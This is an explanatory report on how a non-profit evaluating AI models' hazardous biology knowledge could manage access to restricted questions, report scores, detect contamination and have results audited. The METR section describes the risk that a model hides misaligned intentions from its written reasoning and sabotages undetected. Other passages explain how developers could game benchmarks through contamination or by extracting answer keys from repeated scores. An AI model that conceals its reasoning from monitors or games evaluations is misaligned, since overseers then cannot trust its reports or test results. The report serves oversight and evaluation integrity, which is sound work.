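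Several remedies take little effort. The custodian can publish its criteria and standard agreement before anyone applies, give written reasons for each refusal, and report how many requests it approved, refused and kept waiting. YODA posts its reviews publicly. It also hides the applicant's name and funding from reviewers, which makes it harder to punish a critic. An evaluator's committee could hide the same details for ordinary material by having an administrator check identity and conflicts of interest first, but for hazardous material the reviewers have to know who is asking.

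In the global survey, 41% of committees required a unanimous vote, which would let a single hostile member block a critic's access. The non-profit's committee could decide ordinary questions by majority and require unanimity only for hazardous ones.

Rejected applicants also need a way to appeal. IBBIS lets them reply to its reasons, and dbGaP lets them revise and resubmit, but they may face the same committee again. An appeal to two or three outsiders would be fairer. If the committee misses its 60-day deadline, the request should go to those outsiders automatically rather than count as approved, because a missed deadline doesn't justify releasing a dangerous answer key.

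### Three requests for the 200-question test

Suppose a university biologist has written two scathing articles about the non-profit's test. She believes many answer keys are wrong and asks for all 160 regular questions, their keys and every transcript. She has no ties to an AI developer and no training in biosecurity.

The committee should let her read the 130 ordinary questions and their keys in the secure environment. Making her choose a sample in advance would be unreasonable, since she cannot know which keys are faulty until she has seen them. She can then request the transcripts for any question she disputes. The committee should refuse her the 30 hazardous questions but offer to have a vetted specialist apply her method to them and report how many keys fail. Her articles matter to the decision only as evidence that she has thought about the subject. The custodian may stop her from quoting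 live questions, but it must let her publish the number of errors she finds.

The second request comes from a developer whose model did worse than a competitor's. The company wants the questions and answer keys so it can find out why, and it promises not to train on them.

The committee should refuse the request because the published terms exclude people who work for AI developers, and a promise that nobody can verify does not justify an exception. The custodian can instead run the test on the company's next model and return a rounded overall score, under a contract that forbids the company to log the questions. If the company thinks the questions are unfair, it can propose an independent expert with no financial ties to it. That expert could read the ordinary questions and publish a judgement without revealing the questions to the company.

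A programmer with no employer, university or grant is the hardest of the three to verify. He has written a tool that detects grading mistakes and wants to try it on all 1,300 ordinary transcripts. Under Carter and Butchello's framework, he could show government identification on a video call, point to his published code and explain why he works alone. The committee could also speak to someone who has used the tool.

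If those checks go well, the committee should approve access to 200 transcripts from 20 questions for six months, inside the secure environment and free of charge. It should not send him copies, because no institution could be held responsible if they leaked. The custodian would need to install his tool in the environment and confirm that it doesn't send text to an outside AI model. If 200 transcripts are too few to measure how often the tool is right, he can ask for more, and by then the committee will have a log of how he handled the first set.

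## Writing the public summary of results

Most readers will never apply to the committee. A journalist or an official will read a page or two of results and use them to decide whether to believe the evaluator. ISED sets the reasonable aim that this page should let readers judge the quality and limits of the evaluation, and let other evaluators repeat it where feasible. Few outsiders can repeat a test whose questions are restricted, so the non-profit's summary has to give readers more help in judging it.

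### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, turns this aim into a checklist. They designed it for chemical and biological tests with set questions, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a report should state |
|---|---|---|
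| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability being tested and who might misuse it; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; an example question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards in place; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
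| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what would have changed it; how the model may soon improve; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

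Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, so few tests have to meet all 28. If the non-profit uses an AI model to grade the answers and compares its scores with human experts' scores, 23 of the criteria apply.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report earns one point for meeting the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for the minimum alone, and nothing for less. For example, a score with a labelled margin of error earns half a point, and adding the number of runs earns the other half. Only information in the report counts, even if the developer has published more elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. But they grade only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if its developer described it thoroughly.

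The criterion most likely to worry an evaluator with hazardous material calls for an example question and answer. STREAM allows the evaluator to redact major parts of the example, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, the evaluator must also state whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat. McCaslin and colleagues provide an invented example that redacts the organism and the laboratory steps but still shows the structure of the question, the number of missing steps and their approximate length. A note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

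The non-profit could treat one of its 30 hazardous questions in the same way:

> An experiment with [organism] failed at [step], although the controls worked. Which of these five explanations is most likely, and which single test would confirm it? [Five explanations, about 20 words each.]

This shows readers that the model has to diagnose a fault rather than recall a fact. The ten examples that the non-profit wrote for publication would not quite meet the criterion, because they are not part of the test. Where other sensitive details are omitted, STREAM allows an attestation instead.

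### How three reports measured up

In October 2025 Tom Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two researchers graded separately, and then all three discussed the results. They let the companies' safety teams object before settling the grades.

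For 16 of the 23 criteria they considered, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test. For eight of those 16, at least one report met it fully. The reporting on individual tests met considerably fewer criteria. The Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

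No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, and readers could not tell whether answering them required the model to retrieve facts or to make plans.

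Reed and colleagues also show how an omission can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

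OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for using the easier format, because it published its report before SecureBio published the recommendation.

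Nobody seems to have published STREAM grades for the 2026 reports. The nearest equivalent is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, for which seven experts graded nine companies. On risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests and elicitation, the experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four companies an F. These grades reflect how well a company assesses risk, so they are a poor guide to whether it reports a particular score in enough detail for readers to interpret it.

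At least one 2026 report, the *Beam Model Technical Report*, does include the sort of detail recommended in STREAM. It specifies three attempts at each question and a limit of 65,536 output tokens (pieces of words) per model call. For several open-ended tests, the developer also classifies refusals separately from correctness.

### What the non-profit's numbers establish

Suppose the non-profit tests a new model by asking it each question ten times. The non-profit counts a question as correct if the model gets it right at least six times. The model gets 132 of the 160 regular questions correct, or 82.5%, and 26 of the 40 holdout questions, or 65%.

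The 95% interval for the regular score is about 76% to 88%. It allows for the fact that the experts could have written a different 160 questions, on which the same model would have done a little better or worse. An evaluator could easily report a much narrower interval by mistake. Ten runs of 160 questions produce 1,600 answers, and treating them as independent gives an interval of about 81% to 84%. But a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again, so repeated runs reveal little about how it would handle new questions. STREAM leaves the choice of interval to the evaluator, so a report could get full marks with the misleading one. The evaluator should therefore explain in the summary what the interval covers.

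The gap between the two scores is 17.5 points. Its margin of error combines the uncertainty in both:

1.96 × √(0.825 × 0.175 / 160 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.16, or 16 points

The interval for the gap therefore runs from about 2 to 33 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the model had done as badly on the regular questions as on the holdout set, it would have answered 104 of them correctly, not 132. Memory might account for those 28 extra correct answers, but the number could be as low as three or higher than 50.

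Most of the uncertainty comes from the small holdout set. Splitting the 200 questions evenly would reduce the margin only from 16 points to 12 and leave fewer questions for regular use. The non-profit would need a bigger test to measure contamination precisely.

The holdout questions may also be harder, which could produce a gap without contamination. The non-profit can check this by comparing how its human experts scored on the two sets, or how older models scored before any developer had access to the questions. If an older model scored 70% on one set and 69% on the other, contamination would be a much more likely explanation for the new model's gap. A small gap would not prove that the model is uncontaminated, because a developer that logged both sets during an earlier test could have trained on both, raising both scores.

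Readers also need to know what the scores mean for risk. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the evaluator states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the non-profit had set the same threshold, neither score would let it rule out the ability. However, the holdout score is much weaker evidence that the model exceeds the threshold, because its interval runs from about 50% to 80%.

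The core of the summary might read:

> We tested whether [model and version] could help a novice find the fault in a failed laboratory experiment. The developer switched off its filters and gave us a variant without trained refusals. The model answered 132 of our 160 regular questions (82.5%; 95% interval 76% to 88%) and 26 of our 40 private questions (65%; 50% to 80%). These intervals allow for our choice of questions. We asked each question ten times and counted it as correct if at least six answers were right. [Number] experts averaged [score] on the same questions. The gap of 17.5 points (2 to 33) suggests that the model may have trained on some of the regular questions, so we give more weight to the score on the private questions. Before the test, we told [independent body] that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks this ability. Both scores are above 60%, so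 we cannot rule out the ability. We tried two sets of prompts and report both at [link]. We did not test whether a novice could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

### What no summary can show

Everything in that summary could be true even if the test were bad. If eight of the 160 answer keys were wrong, a model that knew every answer would score only 95%, and readers would assume it had failed on the hardest questions. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which scores on several biology tests levelled off well below 100%, partly because of errors in the tests.

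Errors in the answer key can also hide contamination. If a model repeatedly gives the same odd, incorrect answers as the key, it has very probably memorised the key. Someone who could read the questions and transcripts might notice this immediately, but in the summary those answers just count as correct.

Grading has similar problems. McCaslin and colleagues note that AI graders can recognise answers from their own family of models and score them higher. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The non-profit can publish the agreement rate, but readers have to trust that the sample was representative and the human graders were careful.

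Weak elicitation is especially hard to detect from outside, because a model that cannot answer and one that the tester prompted badly get the same low score. Small differences in setup can also affect scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, notes that results on its chemical and biological tests varied somewhat with the model's standing instructions and tools. Removing safeguards does not guarantee the highest score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable.

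An evaluator can at least say what it did not test. In a public summary of its tests of an OpenAI model, SecureBio states that it did not systematically check how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them) and is therefore uncertain whether they would stop a highly motivated user. This disclosure is more useful to readers than a general warning that all tests have limits.

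Selective reporting is worse, because a reader cannot see that anything is missing. A developer could run five tests and publish the three with reassuring results, or try several prompts and report the lowest score. STREAM asks for results under different conditions, or a statement that the evaluator did not test any, but a dishonest evaluator could falsely claim to have tested none. Registering the list of tests in advance helps, because readers can then check whether any are missing from the published results.

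Readers can also compare a report with earlier ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for displaying AI test results, held 101,955 results for 5,816 models in June 2026. Such a collection could help someone notice that a developer had stopped reporting a test, but not that it had run a private test and never published the results.

### How summaries leak

Averages are not always safe to publish, even though they contain no individual record. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that geneticists could tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture, even if that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it.

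Their method compares the person's DNA with the average for the mixture and the average for a similar population, at a very large number of points where people's DNA commonly differs. If the person is in the mixture, the mixture's average will be very slightly closer to their DNA than the population's. The difference at any one point is far too small to notice, but across enough points it adds up to a clear signal.

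Homer and colleagues were interested in forensics, but their work also applied to medical studies, because a table of pooled genetic statistics is much like a DNA mixture. Anyone who had a person's genetic profile could use the table to check whether that person was among the patients, and so whether they had the disease. NIH responded in 2008 by removing such statistics from public access and requiring researchers to apply for them. In 2018 it made the statistics public again for most studies but kept the restrictions for sensitive ones. The attack was possible, but few people had the genetic profile needed to carry it out, and the restrictions had made useful data harder to get for ten years.

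An AI developer can exploit averages more easily than most people could in 2008. It has its own model's answers, and it may be able to ask for a new score every time it changes the model. Suppose the non-profit's 160 questions were all yes-or-no, and a developer could submit as many sets of answers as it liked. It submits 100 sets of random guesses, which all score close to 50%. It reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets. The combined answers will score about 74%, although the developer has learned no biology and may never have read the questions.

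Rounding the scores to the nearest five points stops a developer from testing one question at a time, but it hardly affects this attack, because the developer can ignore all but the most informative sets, which score 45% or 55% after rounding. Item-level scores would make the attack unnecessary, because a single submission would reveal the whole answer key.

A real developer is more likely to do this gradually, and perhaps unintentionally. If it tests 50 versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best, it is selecting partly for luck on those questions.

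The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack like the one with random guesses in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine learning competitions, and proposed a way to limit it. Their method announces a new score only when a submission beats the best announced score by more than a set amount. With a step of five points, it would work like this on the non-profit's regular questions:

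1. The first version of a model answers 120 questions, or 75%. The non-profit announces 75%.
2. The next version answers 124, or 77.5%. This is less than five points better, so the developer sees 75% again.
3. A third version answers 131, or about 82%. This is more than five points better, so the non-profit rounds it to the nearest step and announces 80%.
4. A fourth version answers 132, and the developer still sees 80%.

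The announced score can rise at most 20 times, however many versions the developer submits, so it reveals very little. Someone who submitted 100 sets of random guesses would probably see only one or two improvements and have almost nothing to combine.

Blum and Hardt proved that the announced score stays close to the best submission's true performance on new questions. For *n* questions and *k* submissions, the error is at most roughly a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). This guarantee suits competitions with many thousands of questions. For 160 questions and 20 submissions, the formula gives about 37 percentage points even without the constant, which is too large to be useful. The method may work much better in practice, but the non-profit should not promise that it will.

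The ladder is also designed for people who want a high score. To guard against a developer that wants its model to look harmless, the non-profit would have to announce a new score only when it has clearly fallen. Because the method gives the best result so far instead of each version's own, it is better suited to private feedback during development than to a public record of what a released model can do.

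A small evaluator will probably do better with the simpler rule of giving each developer only a few overall scores. SecureBio already reports only overall statistics. NIST, the US standards agency, began a programme in July 2026 to test models on hidden data. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a similar plan to publish the metric, the scores and their uncertainty for each model and task.

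However, an overall score can hide the change that matters most. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test tasks no longer reveal anything useful about new models, while recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks. Suppose every recent model correctly answers the same 100 of the non-profit's 160 regular questions. A modest-looking rise in the overall score from 75% to 82.5% would then mean a rise from 33% to 53% on the other 60 questions (from 20 correct answers to 32).

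The non-profit could publish a separate score on those 60 questions, once per released model, after checking that nobody can combine it with other figures to isolate a hazardous topic.

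## Having the results checked against the restricted data

A reader of the non-profit's summary cannot tell whether an answer key is wrong or whether someone graded the transcripts carelessly, but a person with access to the restricted files can check and report the answer. Springer Nature and PLOS Biology let peer reviewers ask for material that the public cannot see, but reviewers are usually volunteers and may not rerun the analysis. Some economics journals therefore have staff to rerun it.

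### How economists check confidential data

The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, appointed its first data editor, Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, in 2018. Before publication, his team runs an author's code on the author's data to see whether it produces the paper's tables and figures. The team counts 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports since the checks began in 2019 and now handles about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do nearly all the checks after about 20 hours of training. Vilhuber expects the association to cut the budget.

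For confidential data, the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* limits offers of data "upon request" much as PLOS does. It also asks authors to say whether the data editor or an outside replicator can have a private copy. The AEA Data Editor deletes such copies after the check.

Some contracts forbid even that, so the data editor looks for someone who already has access. The AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* (2023) gives the example of SOEP, a German household survey. Users outside Europe get only 95% of the sample, and Cornell could not agree to the terms of use, so the solution is to ask a data editor based in Europe.

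The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires the outside replicator to have had no part in the research and to disclose any conflicts of interest. The replicator takes the code from the archive that the data editor has already examined, not from the author, and relies only on the written instructions in it. They also consider whether someone unconnected to the research could get access to the data by following those instructions, and report any help the author gave.

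The non-profit could use the same protocol with people its committee has already approved. A researcher with permission to read the 130 ordinary questions could check their grading without a new application. The non-profit should also follow a tip from Vilhuber (2026), in *Reproducibility and transparency in academia, and implications for statistical agencies*. Code no longer runs when confidential details are blacked out. If authors keep those details in a separate file, they can publish everything else, and an approved checker can add the file later. The non-profit could do this with its exact prompts.

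If Vilhuber's team cannot get the data or computing power in a reasonable time, it only reads the code, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code*. The team has run the code for about two thirds of the roughly 3,000 articles it has reviewed.

### Certificates for confidential French data

In France, researchers can have a paper certified without the data leaving the secure environment. CASD is a French centre that gives researchers secure access to confidential data, including official statistics. It works with cascad, a non-profit certification agency. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* sets out the procedure:

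1. The author sends cascad the paper, the code and a file that lists the datasets and software.
2. CASD opens a virtual machine (a self-contained computer system) that holds the code and the confidential data. It is separate from the one the author used, and the reviewer can use it only during the check.
3. A cascad employee, whom the French committee on statistical confidentiality has accredited, runs the code and compares the results with the paper.
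4. The author receives a certificate, and the paper and code normally go into a public repository.

Certification takes 15 to 30 days. The agency charges €500, and from a project's second certificate onwards CASD charges another €2,000 for the environment. In an undated notice, CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot. The price is low because the reviewer only has to run a program and compare numbers. Checking a safety evaluation would cost more if an expert had to read its answer keys.

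The success rate of such checks depends heavily on access. *Reproducibility in Management Science* reports that more than 700 reviewers tried to reproduce nearly 500 articles from one journal. Under the journal's 2019 disclosure policy, they fully or largely reproduced more than 95% of the articles for which they had the necessary data, hardware and software. But for 29% of articles, at least some of the data was unavailable to them, and they reproduced only 68% of all articles. Most of the articles they did not reproduce were ones they could not check.

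A successful rerun also does not show that a conclusion is right. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, found that more than 85% of published claims were computationally reproducible. When they reanalysed the data in other ways, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

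The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, whose first version drew more than 5,000 journals and organisations as signatories, now separate two checks that an outsider can make. Grant, Corker and colleagues (2026), in *TOP 2025*, define them as follows:

- Computational reproducibility: an independent party confirms that the same data and the same procedures give the reported results.
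- Results transparency: an independent party confirms that the researchers did not choose which results to report because of what they found. The checker can compare the final paper with the plans that the researchers registered beforehand.

For the non-profit, checking computational reproducibility means using the graded transcripts to derive its scores of 132 correct answers out of 160 and 26 out of 40. Checking results transparency means confirming that it set its 60% threshold before the test and tried only the two sets of prompts it reported. An undergraduate could do most of this. Neither check would reveal a wrong answer key, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can do weak research transparently.

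### What METR could say about Anthropic's sabotage report

STREAM accepts an attestation from an independent party, such as a government AI institute, in place of sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria where they expect this to be necessary, but developers may also use an attestation for any other detail they reasonably believe should not be public. This is sensible because nobody can list every hazard in advance. However, an attestation can then replace a large part of a report, so readers need to know exactly what the independent party saw and did.

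One of the best-documented examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The subject was sabotage rather than biology, but METR also had to describe evidence it could not show.

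| What Anthropic provided | What METR could do with it |
|---|---|
| The unredacted report and a draft of the internal review | Compare them with the redacted versions and comment publicly on the redactions |
| Answers to METR's checklist of assumptions about the model and its training | Use them and confirm that Anthropic had answered, but not publish the answers |
| Estimates of how much more effective computing went into training Claude Opus 4 than earlier models | Use them, but not directly verify them |
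| Permission to interview staff who had not seen the checklist answers | Interview one employee before publication, and find no substantial inconsistencies |
| Sample data from earlier alignment tests | Examine them as background evidence |

METR had from 20 August until late October to review the material, which only a small team could see at first. It judged that the redactions were small, that the public version marked each one where it occurred, and that Anthropic's two stated reasons for them (misuse and commercial sensitivity) were justified on balance. It said the only redactions that mattered to its own assessment were the computing estimates and some differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Readers therefore know which hidden facts METR's conclusion partly depends on.

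The most useful result came from a follow-up question. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report. A reader with only the public version could not have asked for those details.

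METR still disagreed with some of the reasoning. It thought that Opus 4 might pursue simple misaligned goals without writing anything that revealed them, and that Anthropic was too confident that its tests would show this. But it agreed that the overall risk was very low.

METR worked mostly from evidence that Anthropic supplied. It briefly considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on its own dataset, but concluded that the behaviours in the dataset did not match those the systems were meant to detect. In economics, METR's check would be closer to a careful reading of the code than to a rerun. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood that the purpose was to catch leaks, but this understanding was informal. A contract should specify what a checker may publish.

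In March, METR (2026) did a similar review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and a second review in May (METR, 2026) covered the risks of automated AI research. Each time, METR published an original and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences between them. Whoever checks an evaluator's results should do the same, so that readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

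### How much assurance an audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a light check from a deep one. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

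They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's sabotage review probably belongs near AAL-1, because it relied on answers that METR could check with only one employee. Several METR staff co-wrote the paper, so they presumably know these limits well.

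Published evaluations often leave out the facts a reader needs to assign a level. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.35 for describing what access the evaluators had and 0.15 for who chose and paid them. These omissions are hard to justify on safety grounds, because naming a funder would not help anyone make a weapon.

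### Why the data are not enough to repeat a test

A checker can recalculate the non-profit's score exactly from the transcripts, just as an economist who runs the same code on the same data should get the same table. The checker can repeat the test itself only approximately, because the model may answer the same question differently the second time.

Repeating the evaluation also requires the same version of the model, the same safeguards and the same elicitation. A checker who has only the public version, which is trained to refuse some requests, may get a lower score for that reason alone. McCaslin and colleagues warn that others may be unable to replicate the results even from a very thorough report, because the model version, the surrounding software or the test may be private.

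Developers also change and withdraw models, and most of the models the BioTIER researchers retested had shifted within weeks. If a checker got 70% where the non-profit had reported 82.5%, nobody could easily tell whether the non-profit had made a mistake or the developer had updated the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to come with conditions and to lapse when they no longer hold. Staufer and colleagues suggest similar "obsolescence criteria", such as substantial fine-tuning or a change in how people use the model.

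The AEA requires authors to preserve their data and code for at least five years, but the non-profit cannot preserve a model it does not own. It could ask the developer to keep the tested version available to a checker for a year. It would be easier to bring in the checker while the non-profit still has access to the model. The checker could choose 20 questions, run them with the non-profit's prompts and settings, and compare the answers with the recorded ones.

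### Publishing a hash before the test

Rerunning an analysis will not reveal whether someone changed the data beforehand. Vilhuber describes a case in which someone altered survey data after collection and before analysis, so rerunning the code would have reproduced the false result. One remedy under discussion is for the survey company to post a checksum, a short string calculated from the file, when it exports the data. Anyone with the file can later recalculate the checksum to see whether the data have changed.

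Evaluators can do this with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to make a different file with the same string. The non-profit could use it as follows:

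1. It puts each question, with its answer key and scoring guide, in a separate file and adds a long random string to each one.
2. It calculates a hash for each of the 200 files, puts the hashes in a list with the hashes of its prompts and analysis plan, and calculates one final hash from the list.
3. It posts the final hash in a public register that records the date and does not allow changes.
4. It runs the test.
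5. A checker later receives the list and the files they have permission to read, recalculates the hashes and compares them.

The random strings stop someone who has a question but not its answer key from trying each possible answer until the hash matches. The separate files let a checker confirm the 130 ordinary questions without opening the 30 hazardous ones.

A matching hash shows only that the files have not changed since the date in the register, not that the questions are good or even that the non-profit used them. A dishonest evaluator could register ten versions of a test and later produce the one with the most convenient score, so the register should list everything an evaluator posts. Honest evaluators will sometimes need to correct an answer key after the test, and they should keep both versions and explain the change.

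The non-profit should also hash the transcripts as soon as the test ends. Hashing would expose later edits, but not transcripts invented beforehand. Vilhuber likewise concedes that checksums do not prevent all fraud in survey data.

### Running a private test on a private model

A hash does not stop a developer from logging the questions sent to its servers, and few developers would hand a valuable model to a small non-profit. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper, proposes running both inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot normally look into. In this setting "attested" has a different meaning from STREAM's: the hardware, not an independent expert, produces the signed statement. In outline, an audit of this kind works like this:

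1. The developer and the non-profit inspect the program that will ask the questions, grade the answers and release only the score.
2. The hardware loads the program and signs the program's hash with a secret key that its manufacturer controls.
3. Each side checks the signature and the hash. The developer then sends its model and the non-profit sends its test, both encrypted so that only this program can read them.
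4. The program runs the test and releases the score, with a signed record of the hashes of the model, the test and the program.
5. A reader checks the signature and learns that this model got this score on this test, without seeing either.

If the non-profit had registered a hash of its test, the reader could also confirm that the same test was used. The researchers built a prototype and ran it with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

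Larger models are harder to test this way because they may run across many chips, all of which need protection. Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware. The signed record identifies the model that was tested, but customers may be using a different one unless the developer can prove that its public service runs a model with the same hash.

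The secrecy also makes elicitation harder. If only the score comes out, the non-profit cannot read the transcripts, notice that its prompts confused the model and try better ones. It would have to do its elicitation beforehand on a similar model or let the program search for good prompts automatically. The hardware also would not detect errors in the answer keys, so someone still has to read the keys.

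### What 30 answer keys can show

Suppose the non-profit invites an outside biologist to check its answer keys. The biologist has biosecurity clearance from the committee and works at the non-profit's office, because the 40 holdout keys should not leave it. Reading a key properly takes 20 minutes, so the biologist can read 30 of the 200 in ten hours. The biologist picks 30 at random and finds no errors.

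It would be tempting to announce that the keys are correct. But suppose that 17 of the 200 are wrong. The biologist will miss them all only if every one is among the 170 unread keys. The chance of that is 170/200 for the first wrong key, 169/199 for the next, and so on for all 17:

(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (154/184) ≈ 0.056

A clean sample would therefore occur 5.6% of the time even with 17 wrong keys, and 4.6% of the time with 18, which is below the usual 5% limit. At 95% confidence, the biologist can exclude 18 or more wrong keys but not 17, an error rate of about 9%.

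| Keys read, with no errors found | Wrong keys that the biologist still cannot exclude | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17 | 10 hours |
| 51 | 9 | 17 hours |
| 155 | 1 | 52 hours |

The calculation holds only if the biologist chose the keys, because the non-profit might offer its best ones. It also assumes that the biologist spots every error in the keys they read. If they spot only four out of five, the limit rises from about 9% to about 11%.

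If 17 of the regular questions had wrong keys and the model had matched every one, it would still have 115 correct answers instead of 132, or 72%, well above the non-profit's 60% threshold. The holdout score could fall below the threshold much more easily. The model got 26 of 40, and if only three of those answers had matched wrong keys, the true score would be 57.5%. With a few more hours, the biologist should read the rest of the holdout keys before sampling any more of the regular ones.

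The attestation should make these limits plain:

> I have no financial ties to the developer. The non-profit paid me a fixed fee that we agreed before I saw any results. I chose 30 of the 200 answer keys at random and found no errors. At 95% confidence, up to 17 of the 200 could still be wrong. I recalculated both published scores from the graded transcripts and got the same figures. I compared the test files with the hash that the non-profit registered on [date], and they matched. I did not regrade the transcripts or run the model myself, and I cannot confirm that the transcripts are complete. The non-profit reviewed this statement for hazardous details and asked for no changes.

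## Settling disputes between confidentiality and audit

The biologist could write that attestation only because the non-profit agreed to show the files. In 2020 the company Surgisphere refused a similar request, and two leading medical journals retracted papers that used its hospital data.

The paper in *The Lancet* covered 96,032 patients hospitalized with COVID-19 on six continents and reported that those who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine died more often. CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reported that the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own trial and later resumed it. In an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity*, critics challenged the paper's figures. The BMJ reported that they also pointed out that the paper had no statement on whether its data and code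 were available.

Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors. With his consent, the other three asked independent reviewers to find out where the data came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit to the reviewers' servers, saying this would breach client agreements and confidentiality requirements, so the reviewers withdrew. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) retracted the paper, writing in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could no longer vouch for the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* paper on heart disease and COVID-19 was also retracted. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Retraction* that not all of them had seen the raw data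 and that no outside auditor could.

Surgisphere's reason for withholding its data was plausible, since hospitals often do require companies to keep patient records confidential. But a company with unreliable data could have given the same reason, and nobody had arranged in advance for an outsider to check whether the data were reliable. The retraction notices do not establish that Surgisphere invented anything.

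*The Lancet* changed its rules that September. According to FDAnews' *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data*, all authors must now sign a statement that they had full access to the data, and every research paper needs a data-sharing statement. For papers based on large real-world datasets, at least one reviewer must know the dataset well enough to judge its strengths and limits, and a data science expert must also review the paper. In The Scientist's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal*, Mario Malički, who co-edits a journal on research integrity, welcomed the changes but still wanted to know how the editors and reviewers, including a statistician, had missed what readers noticed when the Surgisphere paper came out.

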